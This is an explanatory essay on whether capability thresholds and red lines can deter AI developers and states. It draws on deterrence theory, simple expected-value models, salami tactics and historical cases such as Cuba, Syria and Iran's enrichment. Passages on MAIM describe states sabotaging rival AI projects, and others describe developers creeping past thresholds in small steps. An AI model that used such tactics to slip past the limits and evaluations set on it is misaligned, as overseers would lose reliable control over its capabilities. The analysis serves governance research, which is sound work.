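# Can capability thresholds deter AI developers from crossing them?

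## What a deterrent threshold is and who sets one for AI

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect that it will suffer harm or fail if it does. Most of the theory comes from the study of war, especially nuclear war, but people who work on artificial intelligence have recently adopted it. Since late 2023, AI companies have published capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability in an AI system that should trigger a safeguard, a halt or a penalty. Researchers have also proposed that rival governments hold each other to similar limits. It is harder to tell when an AI system has crossed a threshold than when an army has crossed a border, because a skill such as breaking into computer networks can improve gradually, and the system's own developer may learn how far it has improved only by testing it.

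### The parts of deterrence

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation report for the US Army, distinguishes deterring people, which means keeping them from something they might want to do, from compelling them, which means making them do something they would rather not do. Some scholars use "deterrence" only for military threats, while others include economic sanctions, diplomatic exclusion and loss of standing. The wider sense is the useful one for AI because companies rarely face military threats but do have fines, lost customers and bad publicity to fear.

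A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the act fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a car owner who fits an anti-theft device or leaves nothing valuable on the seat, so that a thief expects little and tries an easier car. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty that outweighs the gain even if the act succeeds, such as arrest after the thief has driven the car away. Real measures tend to mix the two. Swan counts cameras as denial, but a camera doesn't stop anyone from driving the car away, and most of its effect presumably comes from the fear of arrest.

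US policy on Taiwan has the same parts on a larger scale. *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses it as its worked example. The essay is by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours stopping the development of smarter-than-human AI. (MAIM is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime in which states threaten to disable a rival's bid for dominance through AI.) The United States wants to deter China from a large-scale attack on the island with the prospect of military intervention and severe economic consequences. Weapons that help the island resist an invasion would be denial, and sanctions after a successful invasion would be punishment. According to Mazarr and colleagues, some of the classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive, because an attacker can see the forces in its way but has to guess whether the other side intends to punish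 it afterwards.

A red line is a limit that one actor declares to another, with a threat to respond if the other crosses it. The closest precedent for AI is probably nuclear non-proliferation, where a state can cross the line by gaining a capability, even if it attacks no one. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, describe such lines as limits on nuclear capabilities that a state cannot exceed without risking punishment. A government that wants to stop another state's weapons programme could draw the line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice has weaknesses that the other side can exploit.

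Drawing a line also has drawbacks for whoever draws it. In *Beyond the Red Line*, Herzog (2012) wrote about the limit that Israel's prime minister had just declared for Iran's nuclear programme and pointed out that an opponent can infer permission to advance right up to it. The opponent also decides when to push further. If the opponent crosses the line, the state that drew it has to stop the opponent or see its own deterrence erode.

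A threat is credible if the target believes the other side can and would carry it out. MIRI divides credibility into capability (the technical means) and will (the resolve to act even though acting also hurts the deterrer). Mazarr and colleagues stress that a deterrent measure has value only through its effect on the perceptions of the state considering aggression, and that a state with a strong enough motive may ignore even the clearest warnings.

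General deterrence is the ongoing effort to keep actors from considering an unwanted act. Immediate deterrence has to stop an actor that has urgent reasons to go ahead. It is harder, partly because an actor that has already begun preparing loses something by backing down. Deterring a developer that has paid for a long training run and promised customers the result is a case of immediate deterrence.

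### What developers build and how they describe a threshold

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a government could run its own project. Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called weights. The developer's computers adjust the weights until the network predicts text and other data well, and further training then rewards it for useful answers and completed tasks. Because nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, the developer or an outside evaluator has to run capability evaluations to learn what a model can do. These might test whether it can break into a practice network or find a flaw in a piece of software. The result depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability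 with prompts, tools and further training. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window may succeed when it has a code editor and a hundred attempts.

One example of a threshold is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached this level. In OpenAI's plain-language version, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can "find previously unknown security flaws" and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended targets without a human directing each step. That wording includes no test score, so somebody has to judge whether a set of results amounts to the ability described, and here OpenAI was judging its own model. About three weeks earlier, the company had said only that it "cannot rule out"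 the Critical level and was still running tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the general form of such commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. He calls X a tripwire and proposes six, including the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. By his criteria, a good tripwire has a plausible route to enormous damage, and he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion. A good tripwire also calls for safeguards that are hard to build, because a developer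 can adopt easy ones immediately without a threshold.

Karnofsky's tripwire formula lets a developer reach capability X only if it has safeguards Y in place. He presents this as a way to plan for costly safeguards without slowing technology more than necessary. A company can therefore cross a capability threshold and still keep its promise. Proposals for deterrence between states often aim to prevent the capability itself, or the project pursuing it. "Crossing the threshold" can thus mean reaching a capability without the required safeguards, or reaching or pursuing it at all, and a penalty that deters one may not deter the other. Karnofsky leaves enforcement aside as a separate problem.

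Karnofsky calls the hardest evaluation that a developer could run in practice a limit eval. It might test whether a model can guide an amateur through an entire safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Cheaper tests can cover skills that the full task requires, and a model that fails those is very probably below the threshold. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability outside the laboratory, but the developer would have no practical way left to check. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably act as though the model may well have the ability. Because such evaluations are slow and expensive, some rules instead use a proxy threshold, which is a limit on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

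### Who holds whom to the line

The developer stands in a different position depending on who enforces the limit. There are three relations to keep apart.

A company can set a threshold for itself, in which case it also runs or commissions the tests, announces the result and pays for the response. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. A company can also change a threshold it has set, and the same article reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. Deterrence ordinarily requires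 two parties, so a purely internal commitment is deterrence only in an extended sense, unless employees, customers or investors would penalise the company for breaking it.

A government can legally hold companies in its jurisdiction to a limit by threatening a fine, a court order or the loss of permission to sell a product. Unlike a rival state, it can demand documents, and courts settle disputes about what the limit means. In September 2026, OpenAI called for public rules. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company pointed to state-level AI laws, a federal framework and CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and asked for international standards that would give countries shared definitions of good evidence. OpenAI also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI systems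 until it is safe. That limit has no penalty attached, but a law could add one.

A state can also try to deter a rival state from crossing a threshold. It threatens the rival government whether the developer is a company on that government's territory or a government project, and no court has authority over both states. MAIM is a proposal of this kind. In MIRI's reading, the United States and China each threaten the other's most dangerous projects while restraining their own, and the threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open attack.

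### Seven conditions for success

Abecassis compiled a checklist of what deterrence needs in order to work, drawing on Mazarr's writing among other sources. He wrote it with the governments of the United States and China in mind, and Mazarr and colleagues also confine their study to states. To apply the list to a company, or to a regulator and a company, is to stretch it, though nothing in the wording depends on armies. In plain words, MIRI's conditions are these:

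1. The target cannot carry out the unwanted act without crossing the line. If a state could take over its neighbour by some route that never amounted to an attack, a red line at "attack" would protect nobody.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line, and so can tell accurately when someone has crossed it.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly, so that the target knows where it lies.
4. The deterrer is able to carry out the threat, and the target believes this.
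5. The deterrer is willing to carry it out, despite the cost to itself, and the target believes that as well.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the target expects to gain from the act.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits. It need not be perfectly rational, but it has to take consequences into account when it decides.

The same condition can require different things depending on who is deterring whom. For a company policing itself, willingness means that its managers would hold back a profitable product. For a regulator, it means being ready to take a large domestic firm to court, perhaps one that the government also buys from. For a state that threatens a rival's data centres, it means being ready for retaliation and possibly war.

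Gradual improvement in AI systems makes it harder to meet the three conditions about the line itself and to sustain the deterrer's will. Monitoring is harder because there may be no event to detect. MIRI expects the boost that AI gives to AI researchers to rise smoothly, and notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign government has to follow the same progress from a distance. Clear communication is harder because smooth progress has no natural point at which to draw a line. Karnofsky found company thresholds in 2024 that relied on phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for argument about when a model has reached the threshold.

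The requirement that the unwanted act must cross the line may not hold, for two reasons. Developers can cross it unintentionally, since training aimed at better programming can also produce skills useful for AI research, and new tools and post-training can make a finished model more capable after it has been evaluated. A developer might also stop a little short of the stated level and still have most of what the line was meant to prevent. The pace of improvement strongly affects the deterrer's will, and less directly its means, the size of the penalty and the target's responsiveness to it. Gradual improvement suits salami tactics, which means advancing in steps so small that no single one seems worth a response. A government that would threaten sabotage over a sudden leap in a rival's AI may find it much harder to do so over a model slightly better than last month's.

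## The calculation an actor makes at the line

Before a company or a government crosses a line, it can weigh what it would gain against what the crossing might cost. Call the gain G. The enforcer may see the crossing, with probability q. If it does, it may respond, with probability r, and a response costs the actor a loss L. Under deterrence by punishment the actor keeps its gain whatever happens, so the threat deters when

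q × r × L > G

Suppose an actor would gain 100 by crossing the line, the enforcer has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the crossing, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it responds if it does. The actor can expect a response in 20 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.4), so the loss from a response has to exceed 500 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. That is more than five times the gain, even though neither probability looks especially low. If the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the loss has to exceed 2,500.

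For a company facing a regulator, G might be the profit from selling a model before its safeguards are ready, and L might be a fine or the loss of permission to sell. L cannot exceed what the company owns. If deterrence requires a loss of 500 and the company is worth 300, no fine is large enough, and the regulator has to inspect more often or prosecute more readily. For a state project, G might be a military advantage, and L the damage from sanctions or an attack.

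The actor uses its own estimates of all these quantities, so inspections that nobody expects add nothing to q. It may also weigh them differently from the formula, in which doubling the loss does as much as doubling the chance of detection. (Research on criminal penalties suggests that certainty matters more to people than severity.)

The value of r depends on a choice the enforcer has not yet made. Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a threat burdens the enforcer only if it fails, because only then must the enforcer carry it out. By then the target has crossed the line, and punishing the target may harm the enforcer without any benefit. A target that anticipates this will put r close to zero, however large L is. Slantchev's first group of remedies takes away the enforcer's freedom to back out. The enforcer can automate the response, hand the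 decision to someone less tempted to relent, or cut off its own retreat. But automation is dangerous, because a warning system sensitive enough to catch an attack early will sometimes react to something harmless.

### When the response removes the gain

Under deterrence by denial, the actor keeps G only if no response comes, and it pays some cost k for the attempt either way. The threat deters when

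(1 − q × r) × G < k

With the same figures, the actor still keeps its gain in 80 per cent of cases, so it will go ahead unless the attempt costs more than 80. An enforcer that can both remove the gain and impose a penalty needs a penalty above 400, rather than 500, to deter an attempt that costs nothing. The improvement is small because the enforcer responds so rarely.

Denial works much better when nobody has to notice the act or decide how to respond, as with an anti-theft device. The MAIM proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lacks this advantage. It relies on the threat of attacks on a rival's AI project to keep the rival from using a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Disabling the project would remove the rival's gain, but the attacker must first find it and decide to accept the consequences, so q and r matter as much as they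 do for punishment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accordingly predicts that states will stall each other's AI progress this way only if sabotage is easy enough.

A successful attack may only delay the gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), find it implausible that deterrence of this kind would halt AI progress permanently. As algorithms become more efficient and hardware improves, developers will eventually be able to push past the current frontier without big data centres, leaving saboteurs less to attack. If the delay reduces the actor's gain from 100 to 70, a 20 per cent chance of attack lowers the expected gain only to 94. The actor loses far more if a rival can use the delay to get there first.

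### The loss from coming second

An actor that holds back may still lose something, because a competitor may cross instead. Let p be the chance it assigns to that, and B the loss it would then suffer. If crossing first would spare it the loss, the condition for punishment becomes

q × r × L > G + p × B

If B is 400 and p is one half, the effective gain rises from 100 to 300, and the required loss from 500 to 1,500. B might be the customers a company loses to a better model, or a state's military inferiority. The extra term counts only to the extent that crossing first prevents that harm, and a company that releases a dangerous model early does not stop its competitor from releasing one a month later.

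Whether a given penalty deters an actor can depend on what the actor expects its rival to do. With L at 1,000, the expected penalty is 200, which deters the actor as long as p, its estimate of the chance that the rival will cross, is below one quarter. If two rivals face this penalty and each expects it to deter the other, both hold back. If each expects the other to cross, both cross, even though the penalty and the enforcer are the same. Publicizing enforcement against one competitor therefore helps deter the next.

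In other versions of the race, an actor's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the other side to do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives simple payoffs for a nuclear arms race, which it contrasts with AI. A state gives up 1 to build the weapons and takes 2 from the other if it builds alone. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and the other state loses 2, but if both build, each loses 1. A state is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If each expected a penalty above 1 for building, neither would build.

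Some people hope that the danger of advanced AI will itself deter developers. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two players racing to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks (AGI). They found that both can settle on safe development once the expected harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a race already under way. If an AI catastrophe would ruin everyone, an actor that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same ruin whether it deploys or waits, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at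 an expected loss.

In Tan's analysis, the danger cancels out only if the rival is almost certain to deploy and its system is just as dangerous. If there is only an even chance that the rival will deploy, an actor that waits avoids the catastrophe half the time, so half of the danger counts as a reason to wait. Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, which is what a deterrent is meant to change. Abraham and colleagues modelled the choice before the race begins, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) later extended a game of this sort to risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and concluded that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

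Tan proposes two remedies that fit the inequality well. Private liability penalizes only the player that deploys unsafely, so the penalty does not cancel out. Sharing the prize makes second place less bad, which reduces B. A legislature could impose liability on companies within its territory. Between states, someone would have to find a penalty that hurts only the state that crosses.

### Ten steps that each seem too small

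A challenger may be able to cross the line in small steps, whereas the calculation so far has treated crossing as a single act. Suppose it can get everything it wants in ten steps, each of which harms the enforcer by 10 units, and responding would harm the enforcer by 30. If the enforcer considers each step separately, it lets each one pass, because responding would do it more harm than the step itself. After ten steps it has suffered 100 units of harm without ever responding.

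These are salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021), a game-theoretic article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats each step as a fait accompli, a deliberate change to the status quo made without the adversary's consent. The adversary must then either accept the new situation or start the confrontation needed to undo it.

The ten-step example needs a further assumption. An enforcer that foresaw all ten steps, and could end the whole series with one response, would act at the first step and spend 30 to save 100. So there must be some reason why it doesn't. In Maass's model, the rival accepts a fait accompli when

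C > v × (i + x)

where C is the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the step, i the influence already lost, and x the further loss that the rival expects if it gives in. With C at 30 and i at 10, a rival with a completely reliable response will still acquiesce if it expects less than 20 of further harm. It may simply be short-sighted. It may also doubt that more steps are coming. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that all nine others will follow, and otherwise none, it expects 18 of further harm and lets the first step pass. Or it may foresee everything and have a poor response. If retaliation works only a quarter of the time, spending 30 saves an expected 25, and giving in is the better choice even with all ten steps in plain view.

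The challenger can work on each of these quantities. Maass finds that salami tactics are most attractive under five conditions:

- Retaliation would cost the rival a lot.
- The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the step.
- The step itself is cheap to take.
- The rival has little fear of further steps, or the challenger can calm that fear.
- The challenger expects the first step to open the way to more.

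An actor challenging a threshold has a reason to call each step limited, legitimate or accidental, and to make it hard to undo. It may go ahead even when it expects punishment, if the step is unlikely to be reversed and the gains it would keep outweigh the combined losses from the step and the punishment. Releasing an AI model for anyone to download fits this description well, since a later fine doesn't retrieve the copies.

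Other people's reactions also hold the enforcer back. *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts* (Becker, 2015) describes a "threshold of reaction", the level of aggression that would merit retaliation. Small steps stay below it, and even a step that reaches it seldom seems to justify a strong response, because states expect retaliation to be proportionate. A defender that finally hits back hard may look like the aggressor to outsiders who missed the earlier steps. Unclear lines make enforcement harder still. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) argues that challengers look for grey areas where they can advance without plainly crossing a line, and finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 had targeted such an area.

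An enforcer can defend itself by choosing responses that bring it smaller losses. In the ten-step example, a reliable response that meant a loss of 5 for the enforcer would be worth making every time. Maass therefore recommends that states prepare a range of milder, non-military responses, and that they act in advance to prevent quick and irreversible gains. An enforcer can also make small steps impossible. American troops in Cold War Europe could not have won a land war against the Soviet army, but Slantchev explains that the Soviets would have needed a large and unmistakable attack to get past them, and that the United States could hardly have ignored the deaths of its soldiers.

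Maass's model assumes a long rivalry in which each side counts the other's gain as its own loss. The United States and China may see AI that way, but a regulator and a company mostly don't. A company may release a slightly better model every few months without any scheme behind it. The regulator still has to decide each time whether this release is the one worth going to court over.

### Build-ups that the other side can and cannot see

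Salami tactics happen in the open, but a state can also build up its power in secret and reveal it when it's too late to stop. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine when such build-ups lead to preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. Earlier theorists held that a large and rapid shift in power, driven by economic growth, was enough to cause a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro object that most such shifts come from military investment, which is a choice that a threat can influence.

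Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails when a state's decision to invest in weapons is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. In an example with invented figures, state A is considering whether to give up 20 for a weapons programme that would gain it 100 at state B's expense. B can end the programme by attacking first, in which case B would lose 30 and A would lose 60. If B can see the programme, it will attack, since losing 30 is better than losing 100. A knows that starting the programme would therefore leave it with a total loss of 80, so it doesn't start, and B has no reason to attack.

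Now suppose that B has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If B attacked only when it had evidence, A would gain 16 on average by starting, so A would start. But if B could count on A to start, it would attack without waiting for evidence. And if B always attacked, A would gain nothing by starting, which would leave B with no reason to attack. Any fixed plan stops making sense once the other side guesses it, so the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. With these figures, A starts the programme about 42 per cent of the time, and B attacks about 44 per cent of the time when it has seen nothing. In roughly a quarter of cases, B attacks a state that has built nothing, and in about one in seven, A completes its programme without being attacked. The same uncertainty therefore leads to both hidden build-ups and mistaken wars, as Debs and Monteiro conclude.

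In this example, B can deter A without perfect detection. Once the chance of detection rises above one half, A loses on average by starting, even if B attacks only on evidence. It is a bigger problem if B loses little by attacking, because B will then attack on weaker suspicion. Here B would lose 30 by attacking and 100 from the shift in power, so it will attack without evidence when it is more than 30 per cent sure that A is building. If B would lose only 10 by attacking, a 10 per cent suspicion would be enough.

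The model applies to AI only if a government can choose whether the build-up happens. A state project would meet this condition. A company that develops AI for paying customers may not be carrying out a government decision, and a foreign threat can change its conduct only if its government is able and willing to stop it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) reply that governments may buy strategic abilities from companies, and that rivals may assume close links even where none exist. For instance, Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go, with American state power. Assuming such links could lead a rival to attack a country, but it wouldn't make that country's government any better able to restrain its companies.

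The states must also expect a large shift in power. Patell and Guest note that a rival of the United States might doubt that AI can produce overwhelming superiority, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If state B thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that A's programme would shift power as feared, its expected loss would be 20, less than the 30 it would lose by attacking, so B would leave even a visible programme alone. Such doubt makes war less likely, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that models in which states foresee shifts in power predict too much war. But the doubt also weakens the deterrent, because A has no attack to fear.

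An attack has to work, and its risks have to be ones the attacker would accept. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might take the risk rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. Specialists disagree widely about how likely that is. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end, and work at RAND by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

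AI capabilities are also hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. This puts AI closer to the version of the model in which a build-up is hidden, where the threat of attack doesn't reliably prevent the build-up and an attack may hit the wrong state.

Another assumption of the model is that a state which becomes stronger cannot convincingly promise to leave its rival alone. If it could, B would have less to lose and less reason to attack. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise and see two obstacles. The gain from exploiting overwhelming AI superiority might outweigh any consequences of breaking the promise, and leaders might change their minds once they had the power. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance could be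 enough, because it only has to keep the rival from going to war.

Finally, A has to believe that holding back will make it safer. A state that expects an attack whether or not it builds, or a company that expects a fine either way, has little reason to refrain. A threat's deterrent effect depends on the difference between what happens to actors who cross the line and what happens to those who don't. Suppose the enforcer in the first example responds to 20 per cent of crossings but also mistakenly punishes 10 per cent of actors who stayed behind the line. The loss needed to deter a gain of 100 then rises from 500 to 1,000.

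## How declared limits between states have held and failed

Governments have often declared red lines to one another, and declassified documents and inspectors' reports give a fairly good record of what happened in some cases. Every red line discussed here was aimed at a government, so the closest AI equivalent is a state project or a company that its government can stop.

### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

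In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 4 September, President Kennedy said that about 3,500 Soviet technicians were in Cuba or on their way, but that there was no evidence of an organised combat force from the Soviet bloc, of Soviet bases or of offensive ground-to-ground missiles on the island. He warned that if that changed, "the gravest issues would arise" (Teaching American History, *Statement on Cuba*). He issued a similar warning on 13 September.

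The warnings came too late to prevent the deployment, because Soviet leaders had decided months earlier to send nuclear missiles and the first were already at sea. American intelligence concluded in September that there were none in Cuba, according to a chronology by Slantchev (2004), and a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites only in mid-October. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, explained his government's Cuban policy at the White House, as he reported in *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting*. Kennedy, who had known about the missiles for two days, read his own September warning aloud to him. In his televised address of 22 October, Kennedy (1962) acknowledged that an operation of this size must have taken months to plan.

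Intelligence specialists thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire in about ten days. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* recounts that most of Kennedy's advisers at first expected him to order an air strike, but he refused to rush. He chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back. On 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that the outcome is now seen as "a dangerous draw" that owed much to late compromise and good luck, though early accounts treated it as an American victory.

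Dan Altman returned to the crisis in 2021 with a study of eleven red lines, based on declassified documents. He used process tracing, which follows a sequence of decisions and checks at each step whether people acted as a theory predicts. Altman argues that a government can gain something from a threat it would rather not carry out, if it moves quickly after a violation. During this short period, which he calls a window of credibility, the violator doesn't know whether retaliation is coming and has reason to fear it. The government can therefore offer to refrain from retaliating in exchange for a concession. This qualifies the popular belief that a government damages its credibility if it leaves a violation unpunished.

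Suppose retaliation would do the violator 200 units of harm, and in the first week it puts the chance of retaliation at 30 per cent. It should be willing to give up anything worth less than 60 units to remove the danger. If a month passes without retaliation and it now puts the chance at 5 per cent, it will give up no more than 10 units.

On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy did not retaliate. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the president was under strong pressure to order return fire, according to the ambassador's cable to Moscow, which Altman cites. Khrushchev settled the next day. He had other reasons to settle, and his memoirs give the incident less weight than his son's book about him does.

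The United States did not enforce another part of its September warning. The Soviet Union had sent about 41,000 troops to Cuba, and the settlement over the missiles did not require all of them to leave. Most eventually left, but Altman attributes this more to Moscow's worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats.

He also found that governments often make a clear demand but stay vague about the consequences. All eleven lines come from one crisis between nuclear powers, which may have been unusually afraid of escalation, so the window might be narrower elsewhere.

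### Chemical weapons in Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said that moving or using a large amount of chemical weapons would be "a red line for us". He did not specify the amount. *Red Lines for War* (2015) treats the statement as a warning of possible military intervention, though Obama said only that crossing the line would change his calculus. In June 2013 the US government concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and it responded by promising the rebels more support.

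On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American estimate. Videos of the victims appeared within hours, and United Nations inspectors who were already in the city confirmed the use of sarin. Obama prepared to strike. The British parliament voted against joining him, and he asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes and joined the treaty that bans them, and by the middle of 2014 ships had carried the declared stock out of the country.

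This case fits Altman's window well. The United States gave up a strike it was reluctant to make and got more in return than the strike would probably have achieved, since a few days of bombing could hardly have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

The gain didn't last. Syrian forces later used chlorine, which any country may keep for industry, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. This time President Trump ordered a strike, and the US Navy fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. A year later, another chemical attack took place in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France responded with more missiles. Enforcing the line in 2017 hadn't kept Syria from crossing it again, although critics of Obama often say that he should have enforced it.

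A government that is reluctant to enforce a red line can also deny that anyone has crossed it. In March 2024 President Biden called an Israeli ground offensive in the Gazan city of Rafah a red line. According to DW's *Political 'red lines'* (2024), the White House later said that Israel's actions there did not amount to a "major ground operation". Anne Holper, a conflict researcher whom DW interviewed, thinks that failing to enforce a red line can harm the government that declared it more than the violation does, and advises against declaring such lines in public.

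### Lines on the way to a nuclear weapon

Unlike a chemical attack, which is a single event, a nuclear programme develops in stages, as an AI system's abilities do. Altman and Miller identify four kinds of weakness in red lines on such programmes. A line may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from nearby points. It may be imprecise, so that the two sides can argue about what counts as crossing it. It may be incomplete, leaving another route to the same end, or it may be unverifiable.

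Israel benefited from an imprecise limit. It promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968, during talks on a sale of fighter jets, American officials asked what "introduce" meant, and Israel's ambassador argued that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. India similarly described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion.

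In 1984 the Reagan administration asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, a precise but arbitrary limit. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Pakistan went past 5 per cent within a few years, but the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and kept sending aid until 1990. A 2015 nuclear agreement set similarly arbitrary limits for Iran. In November 2016 inspectors found that Iran again held more heavy water, a material for certain reactors, than the agreement allowed, but the excess was too small for anyone to abandon the agreement over it.

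Work on designing a weapon is particularly hard to verify. American intelligence announced only in 2007 that Iran had halted such work in 2003. Researchers disagree even in hindsight about which countries had weapons programmes. One of the data sets that Altman and Miller use classifies Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having pursued nuclear weapons, while another classifies them as having only explored the idea.

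A nuclear test is much easier to detect, since seismic stations around the world can record it. The United States pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test. Israel and South Africa never tested openly (though a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979 may have been a secret test), and Pakistan waited until India had tested again in 1998. That limit mostly held, but all three countries had built bombs without crossing it, so a test would have revealed their weapons too late to prevent them.

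Drawing the line at an earlier stage gives the enforcer more time to act, but the limit then also covers facilities that have civilian uses. In the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea to give up a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and Taiwan to shut down similar work. Both complied, and both had a strong reason to, because they relied heavily on the United States for protection.

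### Israel and Iran's enriched uranium

At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a picture of a bomb. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to about 20 per cent to make one bomb after further enrichment. The drawing confused some of his audience, but analysts generally put the amount at around 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

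Outsiders could check whether Iran had crossed this line. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measured Iran's stock and reported on it every three months. By February 2013 Iran had produced about 280 kilograms of the gas, so by total production it had already crossed the line. But it had converted part of this into a solid for reactor fuel, leaving about 167 kilograms as gas. In November 2013 the stock of gas was about 196 kilograms, so Iran had kept it below the stated amount.

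It isn't clear how much of this restraint was due to Israel's threat. Iran did need some fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and sanctions gave it a reason to avoid further trouble. It also found other ways to advance, since it could turn the solid back into gas and was installing faster centrifuges that would shorten the final stage of enrichment. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticised the early efforts against an Iranian bomb for focusing too much on where to set a red line, and compared this to Cold War debates that counted weapons and neglected what the Soviets wanted.

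Negotiation then did more to limit Iran's enrichment than the red line had. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted its remaining stock. A fuller agreement in 2015 set lower limits in return for sanctions relief, but the United States abandoned it in 2018. Iran gradually began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent. In 2022 it held more 20 per cent material than Netanyahu's line would have allowed, but no Israeli air strike followed. Saboteurs, widely believed to be working for Israel, had already damaged Iran's main enrichment plant without stopping its progress in enrichment.

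Even then, people who wanted a red line disagreed about where to draw it. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), a paper for a Washington think tank that supports close military ties with Israel, urged American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a red line. It cited a July 2024 assessment by the US Director of National Intelligence that Iran's activities had left it better placed to produce a nuclear device if it chose to.

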